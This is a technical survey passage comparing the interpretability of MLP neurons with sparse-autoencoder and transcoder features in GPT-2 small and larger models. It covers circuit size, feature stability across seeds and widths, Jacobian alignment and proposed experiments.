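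The full set of neurons did nearly as well as the SAEs at detection, but it isn't sparse. With only ten neurons kept per token, the detection score fell slightly below that of a model with random weights. Ten is a severe limit, since other studies of thresholded neurons keep between 32 and 256. Even so, the title's claim that neurons are "nearly as interpretable" depends on how many neurons are kept per token.

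Neurons did better than SAEs on absorption, which measures how many features a dictionary needs for one simple concept, such as words starting with "S". The neurons scored close to zero, the best possible score, while the SAEs scored 0.087 in Gemma and 0.097 in Llama. But the models with random weights also scored below 0.01, so a low score does not show that the units are useful.

Ye and colleagues found that neurons and SAE features scored in a similar range on all eight of the benchmark's measures, and that both did badly on some. One test, like the experiment on countries and continents in GPT-2 small, changes one fact about an entity and checks that the others stay the same. Both kinds of unit were better at preserving the other facts than at changing the intended one. The researchers also inspected units by hand and found recognisable concepts about as easily among the neurons as among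 the SAE features.

### Circuits of about 100 neurons

For Arora and colleagues, the main problem with earlier baselines was that many studies had compared features with the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output instead of its neuron activations. In GPT-2 small, the output is the 768 numbers the layer adds to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, while the layer has 3,072 neuron activations. Chaudhary and Geiger's geography test, for example, used residual stream axes as its "neurons."

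Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B by testing the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They built and tested circuits as Marks and colleagues did, keeping the units with the largest estimated effects and replacing the rest with average values. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

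The researchers closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a better way of estimating effects. Integrated gradients moves a unit's activation from one value to another in small steps and averages the slope of the model's output along the way. RelP treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number. Llama's MLP layers use the function SiLU(z) = z × s(z), where s(z) rises from 0 to 1. At z = 2, s(z) is 0.88 and the function's value is 1.76. The function's slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which overstates the effect of raising z from 0 to 2. RelP holds s(z) at 0.88 and gets 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, the correct answer. GPT-2 small's GELU has the same form, so the method would also work on that model.

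With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. About 200 preserved nearly all of the model's preference, and removing those 200 destroyed nearly all of it. These counts treat a neuron as separate at each token position, and the model has 458,752 MLP neurons. The researchers selected neurons on 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others, so the neurons weren't chosen to fit the test sentences.

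The circuit is small partly because the task is narrow. The average values that replace the other neurons come from similar sentences, so they still carry the information those sentences share, such as that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons therefore explain why the model predicts "have" rather than "has", but not why it predicts a verb.

A small circuit could also consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues addressed this with questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as mapping the city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

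### Correcting for the discarded neurons

*Circuit Tracing* also included a neuron baseline. At any given number of active units, neurons had a higher FVU than transcoders and changed the model's predictions more. The October 2026 study of sparsified MLPs repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B and at first got an even worse result for neurons. Their FVU was above 1, which means the MLP's average output would have been a better approximation than the top neurons' output.

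The researchers then multiplied the neurons' combined output y by a trained matrix:

ŷ = W_recon y + b.

If the discarded neurons tend to push in the same direction as the kept ones, a matrix can make up for their absence. Suppose the kept neurons write (2, 1) on one token and (4, 1) on another, while the full layer writes (3, 1) and (6, 1). A matrix that multiplies the first number by 1.5 corrects both outputs. The matrix does not change which neurons are active or add new ones. Folding it into the output weights makes neuron j write W_recon vⱼ instead of vⱼ. The neurons keep their original input weights, but their outputs are no longer exactly those of the model.

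With this correction, the neurons changed Gemma 3 4B's predictions less than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but the neurons' FVU was still substantially higher. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input, as in a skip transcoder, reduced the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. The researchers found the same general pattern in other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They concluded that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction but is not relevant to the model's behaviour.

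But the comparison may favour neurons. The researchers trained the corrections partly to reduce KL divergence, and they describe this training only for the neuron-based substitutes. Dictionaries usually learn from reconstruction error alone. Training on predictions can make a large difference, as it did for Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs. A stricter test would add the same matrix to the transcoders and train it the same way.

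Some transcoders still scored higher than neurons on the replacement score, which penalises influence that passes through error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better, but TopK transcoders did not.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recommends keeping about 64 neurons per token in future baselines and advises against transcoders with an expansion factor below 4. Dunefsky and colleagues' GPT-2 small transcoders have eight features per neuron, so they are wide enough for a reasonable comparison.

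### Sorting excerpts and finding word pairs

The same study used sort evaluations to compare the readability of neurons and features. In each trial, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, received ten excerpts that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one more from one of the two groups. It then matched the extra excerpt to a unit, so guessing would be right half the time. Each comparison used 500 trials, which gives a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points at 90% accuracy.

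Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the strongest activations. Both scored lower when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably further. The neurons' strongest activations are therefore about as easy to recognise as the features', but their weaker ones are more mixed.

Sorting is a fairly lenient test. A neuron that fires on both years and place names could pass if the ten excerpts included both, because a new excerpt about Leeds would still fit that neuron better than it would fit a unit for cooking. The test shows whether people could tell two units apart, which they can do even when a unit has more than one meaning.

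The researchers also looked for the single neuron or feature that best detected each of 113 properties of text. In all eight models, neurons did as well as transcoders or better. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a unit is more active on a random passage with the property than on a random passage without it. The neurons' average advantage ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B. It is unclear how sparse these neurons were. The paper's text describes them as thresholded, but its results table describes them as dense, meaning all of them could be active. Sparsity could affect the result, since the neurons in Ye and colleagues' study detected properties less well when only ten could be active.

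Transcoders did better at detecting specific pairs of words, such as "social security". The researchers tested 1,500 common pairs and made the task harder by including passages with only one of the two words. The best neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988, close to the maximum of 1. But the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

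A neuron can have a high AUC without being dedicated to the phrase being tested, because the test compares only a few kinds of passage. Suppose a neuron fires at 9 on medical insurance, at 2 on "social security" and at 0 on "social" or "security" alone. It separates the test passages perfectly, but someone reading its strongest examples wouldn't describe it as a neuron for "social security". An explanation of how the model handles the phrase would have to combine this neuron with others, whereas a transcoder may have one feature for the phrase.

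Not all transcoders find these pairs. On Qwen 3 4B, the strongest example for a plain TopK transcoder's features contained the right pair in only 2.6% of cases. A version trained to work at several widths at once reached 21.7% with the same AUC. The researchers are also unsure whether the original models represent the pairs as single units or the transcoders create them.

The researchers think transcoders are most likely to be worth using in early layers, because these layers combine words into phrases. GPT-2 small has only 3,072 neurons per layer, so it has even less room than these models for neurons that each detect one phrase. Its transcoders could have a large advantage on word pairs, but this would need testing.

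### The dispute over readable neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay makes a much broader claim than any of these comparisons. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the essay splits neurons the same way as the fair baseline for gated layers.

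Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only about 1.7% of the model's neurons interpretable.

A random sample of 500 is large enough to estimate such a share to within about four percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. The 2023 project scored written descriptions by how well a language model could use them to predict activations, whereas the new audit tests whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron that fires strongly on years and weakly on place names could pass the audit but get a low score if the test passages mostly mention places. The 2023 figures also varied with the criterion. The 1.7% comes from what Cammarata calls the project's most generous measure,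 while only about 0.3% of neurons scored at least 0.8.

Better tools could also explain part of the increase, since Cammarata worked with AI models that did not exist in 2023. Measuring their effect would require running the old scoring method with new models or applying the new standard to the old descriptions. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi similarly objects to comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. That comparison changes the model as well as the method.

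The essay acknowledges that its percentage depends on what counts as one meaning. Including weaker activations usually adds related meanings. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts ships and steam engines as one meaning will get a higher percentage than someone who counts them as two. Sort evaluations raise the same issue, because neurons matched features only at their strongest activations.

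According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda found the work interesting but said that several of its examples still looked polysemantic and that it did not significantly change the overall state of interpretability. He considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose, and he doubts that readable neurons would be enough for safety. The worry, Hindustan Times reports, is that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does without being sure they understand all of it. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do something different in combination with another neuron. This objection applies to transcoder features too, and they also leave a reconstruction error to explain.

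*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that followed in November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers consist of many small networks, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easier because the passages where the neuron did not fire were random text. The descriptions also worked best for strong activations. Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were truly polysemantic.

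In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found a neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs but has the same effect for both. It promotes "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

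Their approach suits GPT-2 small's neurons because each one also writes a multiple of one fixed vector. But a neuron's activation can still leave its input ambiguous. When a neuron responds to both passwords and the Bible, an explanation needs other neurons to establish which one the text is about. The same was true of the neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model that responded to citations and Korean text.

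*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. In open-weight models, neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results support using neurons as a starting point, since neurons need no training, but don't show that neurons give a complete explanation.

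### How many neurons a prediction needs

An explanation that needed thousands of neurons for each token would be hard to use, even if every neuron were readable. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the experts chosen for each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They left one expert, which is active on every token, unchanged.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted that month, used the same 2.9% limit to test 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number also rose with size in the other three model families that don't use mixture-of-experts.

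These counts are far above the 100 to 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits because the model has to keep nearly its whole prediction intact on ordinary text, not just one choice between two verbs. The counts are probably also higher than necessary, since setting the discarded neurons to zero is the harshest version of the baseline. A trained correction like the one for Gemma 3 4B might reduce the number of neurons needed substantially.

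GPT-2 small was not among the 23 models. If it needed the same share as the smallest Gemma 3 model, it would have to keep about 14,000 of its 36,864 neurons for each token, while twelve transcoders with 50 active features each would use 600 units. But the neurons would be more accurate, because a 2.9% rise in GPT-2 small's loss of 3.59 nats is about 0.10 nats, while replacing all 12 MLP layers with transcoders raised the loss by 0.64 nats, or 18%. A fair comparison would apply the same kind of correction to both substitutes, lower k until the thresholded neurons also raised the loss by 0.64 nats, and then compare k with the transcoders' L0.

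## Checking whether features reflect the layer or the training run

GPT-2 small has a fixed set of MLP neurons. A transcoder's features depend on the layer, but also on the transcoder's width, sparsity penalty and random initial weights. Retraining it might produce different features that preserve the model's predictions just as well and are just as easy to describe. Researchers have checked for this problem by retraining dictionaries, changing their width, comparing their features with neurons and testing how the features respond to small changes in the input.

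### Training again from another seed

The random seed determines a dictionary's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP layer. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seeds differed.

Features have no natural order, so the researchers had to work out which ones correspond. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose one dictionary has features A, B and C, the other has P, Q and R, and their similarities are as follows:

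| | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.7, A and B both have a match if each can take its nearest neighbour, because P is close to both. Paulo and Belrose allowed each feature only one partner and chose the pairing with the highest total similarity. In this example, that pairs A with P, B with Q and C with R, so only A has a match. They paired encoder and decoder vectors separately, and called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. In practice, taking nearest neighbours gave almost the same number of shared features.

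A threshold of 0.7 is strict, because among 30,000 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the one closest to a given vector would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs, including these two, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

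Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. So a good description doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature. Heap and colleagues also showed, using random models, that features can have good descriptions even when the model is untrained.

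Overlap fell when the SAEs had more features or allowed more of them to be active, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, and SAEs on the MLP shared more than SAEs on the residual stream.

Other results for GPT-2 small's residual stream also suggest high stability with an L1 penalty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of features had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size when matched by decoder similarity alone. Braun and colleagues got similar results with two different seeds at layers 2, 6 and 10, even though the seed also changed the training text. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders for GPT-2 small use ReLU and an L1 penalty, so their features may be more stable than the 42% figure suggests. However, none of these experiments used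 transcoders.

A feature can also fail to match because two runs have divided the same information differently. Suppose one run learns three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also perpendicular to each other. Features from different sets have a similarity of at most 0.67, so none counts as shared, even though both sets span the same space.

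Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared features across 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2's layer-7 residual stream. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features rarely matched individually, though as a group they spanned much the same subspace in every run.

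Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. The descriptions of unstable features tended to be about spelling and punctuation, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

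This is more reassuring about the dictionary as a whole than about a circuit diagram. If another training run would divide the space differently, an explanation that names one of these features partly describes the run as well as the layer.

### Splitting, combining and absorption

Changing the dictionary's width changes the features more systematically. A wider dictionary often splits a broad feature into several narrower ones, as when Bricken and colleagues' single base64 feature became three. If widening a dictionary only split features, one could think of a narrow dictionary as a coarse but complete summary of a wide one.

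Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs could find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small's layer-8 residual stream, with between 768 and 98,304 features.

The first method, stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably had that information already, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Decoder similarity predicted fairly well whether the error would rise or fall, with a threshold of about 0.7.

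Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs. The smallest SAE's error therefore came partly from missing features, not only from features that were too broad.

Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. An SAE could describe every coloured shape using six features with two active at a time, or using nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though they contain no new information.

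To look for such combinations, the researchers trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one of the large SAEs. This meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each vector. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of one feature's units and five features to choose from, it picked the right feature 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so its units only partly described many of the features.

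Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives the right set of features and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task. Comparing features with neurons may therefore give different results at different widths.

Absorption is a related problem that can make a feature's description wrong. Suppose the activation for "lion" contains a "starts with L" direction and a perpendicular "lion" direction, each with a strength of 1. Two features would have a total activation of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions needs only √2, or about 1.41, for the same reconstruction. The L1 penalty favours the single feature, so the "starts with L" feature stays off for "lion". Someone who reads its other examples would wrongly describe it as firing on all words that start with L.

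It is unclear how often this happens in MLP layers. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, but they warned that the usual test was developed mostly for the residual stream. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports neither splitting nor absorption in its transcoders under ordinary training.

### Neurons inside the transcoder

Neurons give a fixed point of comparison, because they are part of the model and do not depend on how anyone trains a dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* defines a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. In GPT-2 small, transcoder feature i with encoder eᵢ and decoder dᵢ would qualify if, for some neuron j,

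cos(eᵢ, uⱼ) > 0.7 and cos(dᵢ, vⱼ) > 0.7.

A feature counts only if it detects what a neuron detects and writes what that same neuron writes. For gated MLPs, the researchers used the sum or difference of a neuron's gate and up vectors as its input vector, depending on the sign of its activation.

In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up between 4% and 31% of the dictionary in the second half of each model's layers. These features fire more often than others, so they made up a larger share of activations. That share averaged over half in seven of the transcoders and between 14% and 48% in the other six. It was usually lower in the first half of the layers.

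Neuron features copy their neurons only approximately. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, counting a neuron as firing when it was among the 32 most active in the layer. It seems to fire in only some of the contexts where the neuron is active. That could make the feature easier to interpret, since neurons tend to respond to a more mixed set of contexts at lower activations.

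The researchers then combined this comparison with the seed test. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 features active per token, and counted features whose encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other run:

| Features in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
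| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 85% of the neuron features recurred at each of these widths. These features made up 78% of the shared features in the narrowest transcoder and 48% in the widest. Widening the transcoder added few stable features. Only about 2% of the million features, or 22,000, were shared, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron units, counting each sign separately.

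The pattern was much weaker in transcoders trained with JumpReLU. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without matching a neuron, and the researchers do not explain what they are. This exception is important for GPT-2 small because its published transcoders do not use TopK either.

The same researchers also trained two SAEs on the layer's MLP output and compared both vectors of each feature with the neurons' output vectors. They used a looser threshold of 0.5 for neuron features. Only 4.8% of the SAE features recurred, and about three quarters of those were neuron features.

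### Responses to small changes

A transcoder's output can match the layer's but depend on the input differently. One way to detect this is to change the input slightly and check whether both outputs change in the same way. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, where the entry in row r and column c is the rate at which output r changes as input c increases.

Take a layer that computes the absolute value of each of two inputs, so that y₁ = |x₁| and y₂ = |x₂|. Suppose the input (1, 1) is very common in the training data, and the transcoder has learned a feature specifically for it:

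TC(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) × (1, 1).

Both the layer and the transcoder output (1, 1) for this input. But if x₁ rises to 1.2, the layer outputs (1.2, 1) and the transcoder outputs (1.2, 1.2). Their Jacobians at (1, 1) show the difference:

| | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer, y₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Layer, y₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Transcoder, y₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Transcoder, y₂ | 1 | 1 |

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each flattened into a vector. The vectors have a dot product of 2 and lengths √2 and 2, so the alignment is 2 / (√2 × 2) ≈ 0.71, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

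The example is a smaller version of an experiment in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025). Olah made one input account for 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned a feature for it that the original layer did not have. Penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's largely removed the feature.

For one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, the Jacobian is

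J_MLP(x) = Σⱼ GELU′(uⱼ · x + bⱼ) vⱼuⱼᵀ,

where GELU′ is the slope of GELU and vⱼuⱼᵀ is the table of every entry of vⱼ multiplied by every entry of uⱼ. A ReLU transcoder's Jacobian is simpler because the slope is 1 for active features and 0 for the rest:

J_TC(x) = Σᵢ dᵢeᵢᵀ, with i running over the active features.

Since this is a sum, one can calculate the alignment for any group of features separately. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports an alignment of about 0.3 for the whole transcoder. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features reached about 0.05. In the last few layers, the other features did better.

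An alignment of 0.3 is better than it looks, because a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian made of only 50 terms. If a layer responded equally strongly in 768 independent directions, the best possible alignment would be √(50/768), or 0.26. Real layers respond more strongly in some directions than others, which raises the limit. In the later layers of Gemma models, thresholded neurons scored about 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders with the same number of active units, so higher alignment was possible with that many units.

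The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is more informative, but the test favours neuron features. The layer's Jacobian is a weighted sum of terms from its neurons, and a neuron feature closely matches one of those terms. A feature that represents a real combination of neurons may match the sum less well. It should still contribute something, though, and the other features at this layer contributed very little.

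### How far features move in training

If training shapes a feature, its encoder vector should end up far from its random starting direction. To check, the researchers saved the starting weights of transcoders with 262,000 features for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and compared them with the trained weights using cosine similarity, where 1 means the direction did not change.

In the TopK transcoders, the typical neuron feature had a similarity close to 0 with its random starting direction. Other features had a median similarity of 0.48, and some were above 0.8. These other features kept much of their starting direction, which helps explain why a different seed gives different features. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features that still fired had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

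Starting each encoder vector near a neuron's input direction raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. With 32 features active per token, a transcoder initialized this way had a higher FVU than an ordinary one (0.209 compared with 0.195) but a lower KL divergence (1.16 compared with 1.29). Two transcoders with very different encoders can therefore perform about equally well, and the training loss does little to determine which is closer to the layer.

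### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders can differ from the model in another way, because a feature that reads from an early layer can write directly to later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a model with two MLP layers and four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer uses those results to compute whether both pairs differ.

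A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer. The original model can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron, so the transcoder had left out a necessary step. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

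The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In a common form of the penalty, the penalty on a feature grows with the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have lengths that add up to 4. Once an early feature is active, extending it to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

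Lange and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small. They trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of separate transcoders, each with 10,000 features per layer and roughly 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the separate transcoders the number was similar across layers. We would expect this difference if early features were doing work that belongs to later layers, but it does not identify a particular step that the cross-layer transcoder skipped.

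In their study of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the text of the MIT software licence. Separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs that contributed to this prediction, and steering those features changed it to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, and its circuit suggested that the model had memorised the text. The verb features also worked on a licence that the researchers made up, which is evidence that the model has more general machinery for such lists. Still, nobody knows the true circuit for this prediction, so the cross-layer account could be partly right.

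*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder tended to resemble a neuron's input vector.

### Features that match no neuron

A feature that matches no neuron can still pick out something real, as some transcoders' features for word pairs did. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives another example, in which Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

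A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest examples were all on "red", and neither was a neuron feature. Each feature's decoder vector was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. The transcoder seems to have combined several mixed neurons into a cleaner unit. Comparing features with one neuron at a time would miss this, so a fuller test would also compare them with small groups of neurons.

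The effects of removing features can be misleading too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found 87 transcoder features that write to the part of layer 18's output used for addition. Removing the 63 that resembled neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers concluded that they were artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, far more than the separate results suggest, so the 24 may matter when the others are missing.

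Jacobian alignment measures only the response to very small changes, while most circuit experiments make large ones, such as switching a feature off. Olah argues that a good transcoder should not match the Jacobian perfectly if the layer is in superposition. When a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, some of the layer's response to small changes is interference, which a transcoder would ideally leave out.

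### Running the checks on GPT-2 small

None of these studies ran the seed, neuron or Jacobian tests on GPT-2 small's per-layer transcoders. The closest results cover the model's residual-stream SAEs, SAEs on GPT-2's MLP, and the number of active features in Lange and colleagues' transcoders. Running the missing tests would take fairly little work, because the model is small and Dunefsky and colleagues published their training code.

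Comparing features with neurons needs no new training. For each layer, one would compute the similarity between every one of the 24,576 encoder vectors and every one of the 3,072 neuron input vectors, then do the same for the decoder and neuron output vectors. Each comparison covers about 75 million pairs. The encoder and neuron input vectors have to apply to the same version of the input, since software sometimes moves the scaling from layer normalisation into the weights. If each neuron had one matching feature, these features would make up 12.5% of the dictionary. Their share of activations could be much larger, so it would be worth reporting too.

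For the seed test, two more training runs per layer would take about 12 hours on one A100, at 30 minutes each. Each run should use the same text in the same order, so that only the starting weights differ. Saving those weights would also allow us to measure how far each feature moves. If many features recurred across runs without matching a neuron, as in the JumpReLU transcoders for Gemma, that would be good evidence that GPT-2 small's transcoders find stable structure not visible in single neurons. We would need to repeat the test with shuffled GPT-2 small weights, since features for common tokens might recur in any model.

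To test the effect of width, one could train transcoders with 6,144, 12,288 and 49,152 features, adjusting the penalty to keep L0 about the same. Stitching would work as it does for SAEs, because a transcoder's output is also a sum of its features' contributions. One would measure error as the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output.

Each Jacobian is a 768 by 768 matrix, small enough to compute for thousands of tokens. The results should include the highest alignment possible with the same number of active features, and the alignment achieved by the same number of thresholded neurons. To test larger changes, one could replace a token's MLP input with another token's and compare how far and in which direction the layer's and the transcoder's outputs move.

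Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder needs a different test. One could count its active features in each layer and look for predictions for which almost all of them are in early layers. One could then remove a middle MLP layer's contribution from the original model. If one of those predictions changed, the transcoder probably omitted a step that the original model performs in that layer. An unchanged prediction would not show that the transcoder was right, though, because GPT-2 small seems able to compensate for a missing layer.
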